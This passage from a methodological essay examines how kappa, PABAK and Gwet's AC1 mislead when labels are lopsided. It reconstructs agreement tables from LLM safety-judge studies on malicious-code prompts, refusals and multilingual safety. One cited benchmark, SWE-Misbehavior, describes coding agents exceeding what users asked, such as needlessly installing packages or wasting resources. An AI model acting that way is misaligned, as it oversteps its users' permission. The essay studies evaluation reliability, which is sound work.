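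Selection can also happen before any judge reads anything. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, had five language models sort 6,675 prompts from eight malicious-code benchmarks into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. These are labels of prompts, so they say nothing about whether any target model refused. On four of the eight collections, almost every prompt got the same majority label. Here they are beside Scam2Prompt, a more mixed collection:

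| Collection | Majority label "code" | Mean observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 of 320 | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 of 473 | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,993 of 1,995 | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 of 160 | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| Scam2Prompt | 971 of 1,377 | 0.901 | 0.768 |

The same judges with the same instructions agreed more often on ASTRA than on Scam2Prompt, yet kappa is below zero on ASTRA and "substantial" on Scam2Prompt. RMCBench has a single label because every prompt in it asks for code, as Young and Moody (2026) found when they inspected it for an earlier release, according to *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. They had also filtered the source collections to keep prompts worded as commands to write code.

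Every RedCode prompt received the same majority label, but the judges agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. They were unanimous on 100 prompts and split four to one on the other 60. Of their 800 labels, 60 were "knowledge", or 7.5%, which puts chance agreement at 0.925² + 0.075² = 0.861. Observed agreement was 0.850, so kappa is (0.850 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or about −0.08. Young and Moody regard 0.850 as strong agreement because it exceeds the conventional threshold of 0.80, but judges who assigned "knowledge" labels at random at the same rate would be expected to reach 0.861.

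Fleiss' kappa also doesn't show which judges dissented. It is the same whether one judge cast all 60 lone votes or the dissents were spread evenly across the panel. In the first case, the other four judges agreed on every prompt, and the obvious next step would be to check how the dissenter read the instructions. In the second, the prompts themselves might be unclear.

### Rare violations and high agreement

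*SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of what coding agents do beyond what users ask of them. To validate its automated judges, it had three people label 200 agent runs and took the majority vote. Two kinds of violation were rare, and selection played no obvious part in that. One was changing the computing environment without need, for example by installing packages, and the other was wasting resources, for example by repeating a command that kept failing.

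On these two behaviours, the judges' agreement with the human labels ranged from 48% to 98%, but every kappa fell between −0.02 and 0.01. Kappa was therefore nearly the same for a judge that matched the humans on 196 runs as for one that matched them on 96.

Do and colleagues don't print the two-by-two tables, but the rounded figures are enough to reconstruct them. With 200 runs, 98% agreement means four disagreements. A kappa of −0.01 then means that the judge and the humans flagged no violations in common, because even one would push kappa above 0.3. Doing the same for the other judges leaves only one set of whole numbers for each behaviour. The last two columns below show the reconstruction, which assumes that the kappas and percentages cover the same 200 runs.

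| Judge | Behaviour | Agreement | Kappa | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Environment | 92.5% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Environment | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Environment | 74.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 51 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Resources | 93.5% | −0.02 | 0 of 3 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Resources | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
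| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Resources | 48.0% | 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 103 |

A program that always printed "no violation" would have agreed with the humans on 99.5% of runs for the environment and 98.5% for resources, more often than any of the three judges did.

Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas largely to the rarity of violations. That explains the result well for the judge with 98% agreement, but poorly for DeepSeek, which raised 103 false alarms on resources. It also does not support the stronger claim that the judges are reliable on these behaviours, since two of the three caught none of the four violations. But four violations are too few to show that those two are bad at catching them, because a judge that catches half of all violations would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

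The team chose Gemini-3-Flash as the main judge because it had the highest average agreement. On whether agents had read the right files, where violations were more common, it agreed with the humans on 96.5% of runs with a kappa of 0.85, which is good evidence that its labels were reliable on that question. On the environment question, it flagged 14 runs, all of which the humans had cleared, according to the reconstruction. Its labels would have given an environment violation rate of 7% on the validation sample, compared with 0.5% from the human labels.

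### What authors print when kappa is missing

Young and Moody also had cases where kappa was undefined. They compared the majority labels of their new panel with those of an earlier panel that shared only one model with it, Qwen3-Coder-Next. Both panels labelled all 320 MalwareBench prompts and all 473 RMCBench prompts "code", so agreement was perfect and kappa was 0/0. Young and Moody print a dash for kappa there and attribute it to the paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described. Strictly, that paradox concerns a low kappa rather than an undefined one, but the dash is still correct.

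Kappa was 0.952 across all four collections that the two panels shared. None of the prompts labelled "knowledge" came from MalwareBench or RMCBench, so the pooled figure doesn't measure whether the panels could tell the labels apart within either one.

Young and Moody report both kappa and mean observed agreement among the five judges, with a warning wherever one label dominates. Their bootstrap intervals need the same warning. The kappa interval for MalwareBench runs from −0.009 to −0.003, which looks extremely precise. The figures imply that about nine prompts received one dissenting vote each and the rest received none. Every resample repeats that pattern with a few more or fewer dissents, so the interval stays narrow even though MalwareBench has no prompt that most judges labelled "knowledge".

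A missing kappa can also obscure how rarely a judge rejects anything. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests a related skill, whether a model declines to answer when the documents it has been given are contradictory or incomplete. Four language models checked each test item, and an item was included only if all four approved it. On the harder of the paper's two benchmarks, every kappa involving Amazon's Nova-Pro is listed as "NA" because Nova-Pro approved virtually every item.

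Nova-Pro approved 98.5% of the items it had written itself, so it did reject some. If the kappas cover those items, Cohen's formula gives a value for each pair that includes Nova-Pro, probably close to zero. Even if Nova-Pro had approved everything, its kappa with any judge that rejected at least one item would be 0. Leaving out Nova-Pro removes three of the six pairs among the four judges, so the range that Muhamed and colleagues report, 0.116 to 0.230, covers only the other three. Entering the missing values as zeros would halve the average. Nova-Pro also rejects too little to add much to the unanimity rule, so the filter depends on the other three judges.

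Muhamed and colleagues found kappas from 0.061 to 0.442 on the easier benchmark and concluded that the models apply fundamentally different standards of quality. But the models approved 82% of one another's items there on average, and approval rates that high can lower kappa even between fairly similar judges. Khandelwal, Young and Moody, and Do and colleagues had even lower kappas but attributed them mainly to the lopsided labels.

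## The case for keeping kappa: a low value is correct

Defenders of kappa think a value near zero is correct when nearly all the labels are the same. They hold that a judge is reliable if it can tell compliances from refusals, and that a run with almost no compliances contains almost no evidence that it can. They therefore consider the 99% agreement reported alongside kappa misleading.

### Reliability as telling replies apart

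*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, a statistical guide for studies with several observers, defines reliability as an instrument's ability to distinguish between patients or objects in a given population. That ability depends on both how much the objects differ and how large the instrument's errors are. A bathroom scale that is off by up to half a kilogram can sort adults by weight but is nearly useless for sorting newborns. Similarly, a very safe target model's replies differ so little that even a judge that makes few errors can have trouble distinguishing between them.

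Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, worked out what this means for yes-or-no labels. Suppose that many interchangeable judges could label each reply, and let πᵢ be the share of them who would label reply i compliance. Let P be the average of πᵢ over all replies and σ² its variance. Two judges picked at random both choose compliance on reply i with probability πᵢ², and both choose refusal with probability (1 − πᵢ)². Averaged over all replies, the probability that they agree is

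1 − 2P(1 − P) + 2σ²

Chance agreement is 1 − 2P(1 − P), so the kappa formula reduces to

kappa = σ² / [P(1 − P)]

The denominator, P(1 − P), is the largest variance that πᵢ could have with an average of P. The variance is that large when the judges are unanimous on every reply, so that each πᵢ is 0 or 1. Kappa is the share of this possible variation that the judges pick up as differences between replies. Kraemer gives two reasons it can be low: the judges are insensitive to the differences, or the differences hardly exist. The model also requires P(1 − P) to be above zero. If every judge would label every reply a refusal, the denominator is zero and kappa is undefined.

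Under the same model, kappa is the probability that a second judge labels a reply a compliance when the first has done so, minus the probability that it does so when the first has labelled the reply a refusal. Take the earlier two judges, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98. When half the replies are compliances, the second judge confirms 88% of the replies that the first flags as compliances. When only 1% are compliances, it confirms 29%. Kappa falls from 0.78 to 0.27 because each flag is weaker evidence of compliance, and anyone reading the safer model's flagged replies should trust each flag less, even though the judges are the same.

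Labelling errors also distort later analyses. Suppose compliances are on average 100 words longer than refusals, and a researcher looks for this difference using one judge's labels. If the judge's errors are unrelated to length, the researcher will find a gap of 89 words in the balanced set but only 31 in the 1% set, where most flagged replies are really refusals. Kraemer shows that such gaps shrink in proportion to kappa. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* similarly concludes that, under certain conditions, kappa indicates how far labelling errors bias the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly two yes-or-no variables are related.

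For the same reason, a judge that always answers "refusal" should get a kappa of zero. Raw agreement can rank such a judge above working ones, as it did in SWE-Misbehavior for a program that always printed "no violation". In AdversaBench, no two judges passed the same item, so a slightly negative kappa fairly describes labels that share no information about which attacks failed.

### Replies to the paradoxes

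Many statisticians and communication researchers see these results as defects. Zhao, Liu and Deng, in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, list 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities in the usual coefficients. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), such complaints have become more common since 2013, especially about Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

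Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, replied to Zhao and colleagues in 2013 that most of their paradoxes came from a misleading use of language. For him, the question is how far the resulting data can be trusted to represent something worth analysing (*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, 2011). If every output gets the same label, the data can't be used to study what separates compliances from refusals, however well the judges agree.

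Krippendorff qualifies this defence in another paper, *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding*, which points out that when labels vary little, the data provide little information about how reliable the coding is. The paper proposes two measures of that information, comparable to the power of a statistical test, to report alongside alpha. A low alpha can therefore result from uninformative data or from careless coders, and you can't tell which from alpha alone.

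The statistician Werner Vach stated this defence in the title of a 2005 article, *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. Kappa depends on prevalence by definition, but raw agreement depends on it too. As compliances get rarer, raw agreement approaches the rate at which the judges agree on refusals, regardless of how they label compliances.

*Navigating the Spectrum*, a comparison of AI findings with radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, calculates prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) but objects that the adjustment removes prevalence effects that carry information. A balanced table would imply that half the patients have each condition, which is false for most conditions. A benchmark author could object in the same way to a coefficient that treats a very safe model as if it complied half the time.

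### Six judges in six languages

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to safety judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They used one set of 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another of 56 queries about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. GPT-4o-Mini answered them all, and the team used Google Translate to translate the queries and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. GPT-4o-Mini also wrote ten paraphrases of each answer in the first set.

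Six language models then judged every answer on six yes-or-no criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. There were no human labels. The team measured whether each judge gave the same label to different versions of an answer, and whether the judges matched one another. Here are the results for each judge's consistency with itself on refusal, as Krippendorff's alpha with raw overlap in brackets:

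| Judge | Advice, six languages | Advice, paraphrases | Violence, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.86 (99.88%) | 0.63 (98.64%) | 0.92 (96.24%) |
| GPT-4o-Mini | no value (100%) | 0.74 (99.01%) | 0.91 (96.12%) |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.16 (99.37%) | 0.64 (98.87%) | 0.86 (93.70%) |
| Command-A | 0.00 (99.89%) | 0.66 (99.47%) | 0.91 (95.97%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 (99.78%) | 0.72 (99.32%) | 0.99 (99.35%) |
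| Gemma-3-27B | 0.00 (99.89%) | 0.82 (99.68%) | 0.96 (98.36%) |

GPT-4o-Mini almost never refused in the advice set. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that when overlap is high and alpha is very low, the overlap reflects the prevalence of one label, not reliability. They warn that authors who report only raw agreement can greatly overestimate how consistent their judges are.

Their results on the safety criterion support that warning. On the English advice answers, the judges overlapped on 74% of safety labels, but alpha was −0.04. Claude-Haiku-4.5 called most of the answers unsafe and the other judges didn't, so the overlap hid a basic disagreement about what counts as safe advice. When GPT-4o-Mini judged its own answers, it gave all of them the same safety label in every language. Its overlap was 100%, but the missing alpha summarizes that result better than a perfect score would.

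The refusal column is harder to interpret, but if overlap is the average agreement between pairs of languages, the printed figures show roughly what happened. Each judge gave 1,800 labels, one for each of 300 answers in six languages. An overlap of 99.89% with an alpha of 0.00 means that Command-A and Gemma each used "refusal" once, for one answer in one language. Gemini's alpha of 0.86 fits one stray label like this plus a single answer that it labelled refusal in all six languages. With no labels missing, this pattern would give an overlap of 99.89%, not the printed 99.88%, so Gemini may have skipped a few answers. The difference between 0.00 and 0.86 therefore depends on how a judge labelled one answer.

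A defender of kappa and alpha can point out that Gemini used a very rare label six times on the same answer, which would almost never happen by chance, while Command-A and Gemma never repeated it. That is some evidence that Gemini recognises refusals consistently, and there is none for the other two.

But six translations of one answer still count as only one answer. About 37% of resamples of the 300 queries would omit it, and Gemini's alpha would then be about zero or undefined. The paraphrase results are also evidence against blaming the judges for the zeros. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that labels were more balanced there, and Gemma's alpha rose from 0.00 to 0.82 although its overlap fell slightly. Consistency across paraphrases is a different test from consistency across languages, but Gemma also reached 0.96 across languages on the violence set, where refusals were common, which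 would be unlikely if it couldn't apply the refusal criterion consistently.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues caution, in describing their methods, that skewed labels can deflate alpha and kappa or make them unstable even when judges often match. That caution fits the refusal results on the advice set better than their conclusion does. Although they are right that the high overlap is not evidence of reliability, the coefficients of zero don't show that the judges are unreliable.

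### Imbalance as a reason for choosing kappa

Vishnubhotla and colleagues call chance-corrected coefficients essential when one label dominates, and other authors also choose kappa because their labels are imbalanced. This reasoning is partly right, because kappa stops a judge from scoring well merely by repeating the common label. But kappa is also least stable when labels are imbalanced, so an author who chooses it for this reason needs enough items in the rare category to support the figure.

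The protection also works only if the author calculates kappa separately wherever the balance of labels differs. Suppose two judges answer two yes-or-no questions about each reply without reading it. Each judge says "yes" to a random 95% of replies on one question and a random 5% on the other. Within each question they agree 90.5% of the time and kappa is 0. If the author pools the answers, half of all labels are "yes", chance agreement drops to 50%, and kappa is (0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81. Landis and Koch would call that "almost perfect", but it reflects only that both judges usually say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

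This matters for studies that combine several criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can judge replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Two people rated 64 replies on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Each rater made 448 judgments, and the kappa between them was 0.80. Three automated judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the two raters' consensus, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74.

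Those are respectable values, and since two human raters agree at 0.80, the best judge has little room to improve. However, some of the seven criteria probably get many more "yes" answers than others, so the overall kappas partly credit a judge for knowing which criteria those are. Reese and colleagues also report agreement for each criterion, and those are the figures to consult before using a judge for a single criterion.

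### Ranking judges across target models

The main objection to keeping kappa is that it depends on the target model's refusal rate as well as the quality of the judges. Suppose one pair of judges has sensitivity 0.75 and specificity 0.90, and labels replies from a model that complies half the time. Their kappa is 0.43. A second pair, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98, is better on both measures, but its kappa is only 0.27 on a model that complies 1% of the time. Ranking judges by published kappas would put the worse pair first.

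Medical researchers have run into the same problem. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values can't be compared reliably across studies. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes throughout, but kappa rises from 0.18 to 0.77 when their matching ratings are spread more evenly across the categories.

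Defenders reply that reliability always belongs to a judge in a given population. No judge has one true kappa that the target model then distorts, just as the bathroom scale has no single ability to sort people by weight. Uebersax, in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, adds that critics who complain about base rates usually assume one specific model of how judges decide. In Uebersax's account, the probability of a positive diagnosis rises with the severity of a case, and the shape of that curve affects both kappa and how it changes with the base rate. The calculations above assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when the target model changes, but they may not. If a safer model's few compliances are mostly vague or partial, judges will probably miss more of them, and part of the fall in kappa will then reflect worse judging.

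This defense of kappa succeeds, but it rules out a common use of the statistic. Benchmark authors usually validate a judge once, on one collection of replies, and other researchers then run it on new target models. If reliability depends on both the judge and the population of replies it labels, the kappa from validation doesn't carry over to those models. Anyone who wants to rank judges by kappa has to run them all on the same replies.

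Even if a low kappa is correct, it does not by itself show that the judge is inaccurate. Kraemer gives the example of a diagnosis with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 for a condition that 5% of people have. Kappa is only 0.448, which Kraemer attributes to low prevalence rather than error, and it may be close to the best achievable in such a population. Few medical tests of the time did better than 0.95 on both measures.

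### What to print beside a low kappa

An author who keeps kappa should therefore give readers enough information to tell a poor judge from an uninformative sample. The most useful addition is the number of times each judge used the rare label and the number of times both used it on the same reply. With those counts, a reader of the six-language study would have seen at once that the kappas of 0.86 and 0.00 differed by one answer. The author should also report raw agreement, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend. The target model and the attack should be named too, because the kappa value applies only to them.

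Authors should also give separate values for criteria, languages or target models whose balance of labels differs. Artstein, writing about language annotation, shows that a single overall coefficient can hide variation between items and between annotators, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data, not just to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

It also helps to state how high kappa could have been, which Kraemer's formulas give for judges of known quality. For judges with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98, the maximum is 0.80, reached when about 32% of replies are compliances, so a reader shouldn't expect 0.95 from them on any target model. When only 1% of replies are compliances, the formulas give about 0.27, so a measured value near that wouldn't indicate a problem. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity have to come from another source, because a run with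 almost no compliances can't supply them.

If the labels have to be better, Kraemer suggests collecting several independent observations of each item. For numerical measurements, averaging three observations raises a reliability of 0.40 to 0.67, and averaging five raises it to 0.77. The gain depends on the errors being independent, which may not be true of automated judges. Extra judges also can't help if none of the replies comply.

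For the table (149, 1, 0, 0), an honest report would give the kappa of 0 and add that the judges agreed on 149 of 150 replies, that only the second judge labelled any reply as compliance, and that the run can't show whether the first judge would recognise a compliant reply. If both judges had labelled all 150 replies as refusal, the author should print a dash and explain why, as Young and Moody did.

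## The case for replacing kappa with PABAK or Gwet's AC1

When two judges agree on 148 of 150 replies but kappa is −0.007, critics of kappa blame the coefficient, particularly its term for chance agreement. They propose keeping kappa's general formula but using a smaller value for chance agreement.

### Two other ways to set chance agreement

PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half:

PABAK = (observed agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × observed agreement − 1

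PABAK treats chance as a coin toss, on the reasoning that a judge who knows nothing about the replies has no reason to prefer either label. A coin toss matches any other judge half the time, whatever that judge's label rates. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein had proposed the same thing in 1954 as the coefficient S, which sets chance agreement at 1/k for k labels, so S and PABAK are identical when there are two labels.

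Byrt, Bishop and Carlin derived the same statistic differently, which explains its full name, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. They average a with d, average b with c, and calculate ordinary kappa on the new table. For example, (147, 1, 1, 1) becomes (74, 1, 1, 74), whose kappa is 0.973. This adjustment raises the count of outputs that both judges labeled as compliance from 1 to 74.

Gwet's AC1 rests on a different argument. Kappa's chance term treats every label as a possible guess, but a judge who reads "I can't help with that" isn't guessing, and a second judge who also labels it a refusal hasn't matched the first by luck. Gwet assumes that judges guess only on some items. Chance agreement is then the probability that they guess and happen to match. With two labels, guesses match half the time. The share of guessed items is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels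 are split. If q is the mean of the two judges' refusal rates, the estimate is q(1 − q) divided by 1/4, the largest value that q(1 − q) can take:

chance agreement = 1/2 × q(1 − q) / (1/4) = 2q(1 − q)

For (147, 1, 1, 1), q is 296/300, or 0.987. The estimated share of guesses is 5.3%, chance agreement is 2.6%, and AC1 = (0.987 − 0.026) / (1 − 0.026) = 0.986.

The differences are easier to see if D stands for the share of replies on which the judges disagree and e for 2q(1 − q):

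| Coefficient | Formula | Value when every label is "refusal" |
|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi (close to kappa in these tables) | 1 − D/e | 0/0, undefined |
| PABAK | 1 − D/0.5 | 1 |
| AC1 | 1 − D/(1 − e) | 1 |

Since e is never more than 0.5, the denominators for PABAK and AC1 are never less than 0.5, so both coefficients are always defined. When every label is a refusal, D and e are both 0, so both coefficients equal 1. As the labels become more lopsided, e shrinks and AC1 approaches observed agreement, 1 − D. AC1 is never lower than PABAK or higher than observed agreement.

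This removes the practical nuisance of missing values. It also gives a perfect score to two programs that print "refusal" without reading anything.

### The studies that recommend switching

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several coefficients on 14 tables of 100 items, modelled on those in earlier papers about the paradoxes. Here are four of them, with B, a coefficient that Bangdiwala had devised:

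| Table (a, b, c, d) | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 9, 6, 45) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| (80, 10, 5, 5) | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| (85, 5, 5, 5) | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (90, 5, 5, 0) | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.895 |

Shankar and Bangdiwala also plotted the coefficients against prevalence for judges of varying sensitivity and specificity, and found that AC1 and B changed less than kappa at the extremes of prevalence. They recommend B, not AC1, together with a chart of the table. B divides a² + d² by the sum of the products of the matching marginals, (a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d).

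Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, drew similar curves for kappa and AC1, assuming two judges with the same sensitivity and specificity. Kappa's paradox became evident once one label applied to more than 60% of items. They then asked three raters to classify 57 randomised clinical trials. The labels for whether each trial was of good quality were fairly balanced, and kappa was 0.74 and AC1 was 0.75. Nearly every trial had the same label for whether it randomised individuals or whole communities, and on that question kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be appropriate to use.

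Their observed agreement for that second question is 0.842, which is lower than the AC1 of 0.88 and so can't be the agreement used to calculate it. The figures fit if 0.842 is the share of trials on which all three raters agreed, 48 of 57. Agreement between pairs of raters would then be 0.895. The raters used "community" ten times, and one of them never used it. If this reconstruction is right, the ten labels fell on nine trials, so only one trial got the label from two raters. The AC1 fairly describes how seldom the raters disagreed, but they hardly ever identified the same trial as a community trial.

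In the same study, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78 for ratings of the trials' design. Zec and colleagues call the AC1 value plausible, but they also attribute the lopsided labels to the raters' lack of expertise in telling the less common designs from the usual one. If that's right, the low kappa reflected a real weakness in the ratings that the high AC1 obscured.

In a third comparison, *Evaluation of Inter-Observer Reliability of Animal Welfare Indicators* (Giammarino, Mattiello and colleagues, 2021) used data from two observers who checked 388 dairy goats on nine farms for uneven udders. The team chose the nine farms from 33 to cover agreement rates from 75% to 100%. Where the observers agreed that no goat had uneven udders, kappa was undefined and PABAK was 1. B and AC1 stayed close to observed agreement throughout, and the team recommends them.

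All three studies count closeness to observed agreement in a coefficient's favour, and Giammarino and colleagues define good performance as closeness to observed agreement and narrow confidence intervals. If closeness is the standard, no coefficient can do better than observed agreement itself. The studies show convincingly that kappa differs from observed agreement when labels are lopsided, which kappa's defenders never denied, but they don't show that this difference is an error.

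### What the replacements can't detect

PABAK depends only on the number of disagreements. The tables (147, 1, 1, 1) and (148, 1, 1, 0) each have two, so PABAK is 0.973 for both, although the judges agree on a compliance only in the first. AC1 moves very slightly in the wrong direction, rising from 0.9863 in the first table to 0.9865 in the second, and B also rises. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's results, (90, 5, 5, 0) likewise gets a higher AC1 than (85, 5, 5, 5).

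This isn't a quirk of small counts. Take the two judges from earlier, with sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98 and independent errors, and make the target model safer:

| True share of compliances | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Like kappa, AC1 depends on prevalence, but it rises as compliances become rare, while kappa falls. Ranking judges by AC1 across different target models is therefore no more reliable than ranking them by kappa, because AC1 would favour the judges tested on the models that comply least often.

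At 1% compliance, two judges with the same specificity as these but zero sensitivity, meaning that they never recognise a compliance, score higher on both AC1 (0.960 to 0.957) and PABAK (0.922 to 0.919). Of every 10,000 replies, 100 are true compliances. The zero-sensitivity judges agree on all 100 because they label every one a refusal, while the good judges disagree on about 18 because one of them misses the compliance. Kappa is 0.27 for the good judges and 0 for the zero-sensitivity pair.

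In SWE-Misbehavior, too, a program that always printed "no violation" would have a higher AC1 with the human labels than the best real judge. For needless changes to the computing environment, its AC1 would be 0.995, compared with 0.98 for that judge.

### TraceJudgeBench: a kappa of 1 left out

*TraceJudgeBench* tests whether language models comparing two answers favour one merely because it displays citations. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had two people label 400 of its answer pairs to check that the pairs were as intended. They omit Cohen's kappa because it "is known to collapse on prevalence-skewed agreement", and report observed agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead.

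For one set, the two people labelled 200 pairs with naturally occurring citations. They agreed on 184 pairs, labelling 183 of them "equivalent" and one something else. PABAK is 0.840 and AC1 is 0.918. If each of the 16 disagreements included one "equivalent" label, kappa for "equivalent" against everything else would be between 0.07 and 0.10. The count of 183 is good support for treating most of these pairs as equivalent, but none of the figures show that the two people would have recognised the same pairs as unequal.

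Another problem is that the printed PABAK for this set comes from the two-label formula, although the annotators had four labels and the printed AC1 fits only if all four were counted. With chance at 1/4, Bennett's S would be 0.893. The difference reflects an old weakness in S, which rises when annotators are offered extra labels, even if nobody uses them.

The paper's main claim depends on another set of 100 pairs, in which one answer is moderately better. Zhao and colleagues argue that judges told to ignore citations start calling such pairs ties. The two people agreed on all 100 pairs, choosing the intended answer as better in 91 and agreeing on some other label in nine. Kappa is exactly 1 when raters agree fully and use more than one label, so it would not have collapsed here, and the paper left out a good result on the set that mattered most. Authors should calculate kappa before deciding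 that the paradox applies.

### Eight models, 40 replies each

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) apply AC1 to refusals in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could call software tools, such as one for sending email. All eight refused less often with tools.

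In the tool setting, Rodríguez and colleagues could check automatically whether the model had made the harmful call, but for conversation they needed a judge and used Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, a safety classifier. Two of the eight models come from the same Qwen3 family as the classifier, so they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relabel 40 replies per model as a check. They measured agreement between the two judges with AC1 rather than kappa because the main judge had labelled 75% to 100% of the replies as refusals, and they report high agreement for seven of the eight models.

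The published figures are enough to recover most of each two-by-two table. For Qwen3-8B, the observed agreement of 0.725 means 11 disagreements in 40 replies. With that agreement, an AC1 of 0.622 is possible only if 67 of the 80 labels were refusals. Each disagreement includes one compliance label, which accounts for 11 of the remaining 13, and the other two must come from a single reply that both judges labeled as compliance. The last four columns below are reconstructed this way. Kappa is a range because the figures don't show which judge gave the compliance label in each disagreement.

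| Target model | Observed agreement | AC1 | Shared refusals | Disagreements | Shared compliances | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.725 | 0.622 | 28 | 11 | 1 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.851 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.744 | 31 | 8 | 1 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.396 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 0.30 to 0.37 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.950 | 0.947 | 38 | 2 | 0 | −0.03 to 0 |
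| Gemma-4-31B | 0.925 | 0.919 | 37 | 3 | 0 | −0.03 to 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.900 | 0.890 | 36 | 4 | 0 | −0.05 to 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.950 | 0.936 | 34 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |

The judges disagreed on two replies from Gemma-4-12B and two from Llama-3.1-70B. Both judges labeled the same four Llama replies as compliances, while no Gemma reply was labeled a compliance by both, yet AC1 is slightly higher for Gemma.

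Rodríguez and colleagues single out Ministral-3-8B as the exception. They suggest that many of its replies were borderline, since it was the only model whose refusal rate in conversation was far from 100%. It ranks last of the eight models by AC1 but would rank second by kappa, because the judges agreed on eight compliances for it and at most one for each of six other models. With so few agreed compliances, the kappas for those six are too unstable to prove that the judges did worse on them, but the high AC1 values aren't evidence that the judges did better.

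If Qwen3Guard had labelled all 40 Qwen3-8B replies as refusals, with the same 11 disagreements, kappa would be 0. AC1 would rise from the published 0.622 to 0.64, even though the two judges would no longer have the one compliance label they shared.

The disagreements on Qwen3-8B could affect the study's results. Qwen3Guard's labels gave that model a refusal rate of 97.1% in conversation, so most of the 11 disagreements were probably over replies that Qwen3Guard called refusals and Llama called compliances. If all 11 were, the judges' refusal rates on the sample would be 97.5% and 70%. The model's reported fall from 97.1% to 53.7% with tools could therefore be much smaller under Llama's labels, though some fall would remain. Llama-3.1-8B may well be the judge that is wrong, but readers can't learn from an AC1 of 0.622 which way the judges disagreed or which one to believe.

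### Unrelated labels and the Landis and Koch scale

Werner Vach and Oke Gerke point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (2023) that two unrelated judges who each label a fraction q of outputs as refusals would be expected to disagree at a rate of 2q(1 − q). Kappa compares observed agreement with expected agreement, while AC1 compares it with this expected disagreement. So for a fixed observed agreement, AC1 rises and kappa falls as the labels become more lopsided.

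It also means that AC1 isn't generally 0 when the judges' labels are independent. If each judge independently labels a random 90% of replies "refusal", they agree on 82%, and AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78. At 95%, AC1 is 0.90. PABAK is 0.64 and 0.81 in the same two cases. On Landis and Koch's scale, an AC1 of 0.78 would be "substantial" and 0.90 "almost perfect".

Vach and Gerke therefore warn against using that scale for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also calls it inappropriate. Adjusting the cut-offs would not solve the problem, because the AC1 for judges whose labels are unrelated changes with how often they label outputs as refusals.

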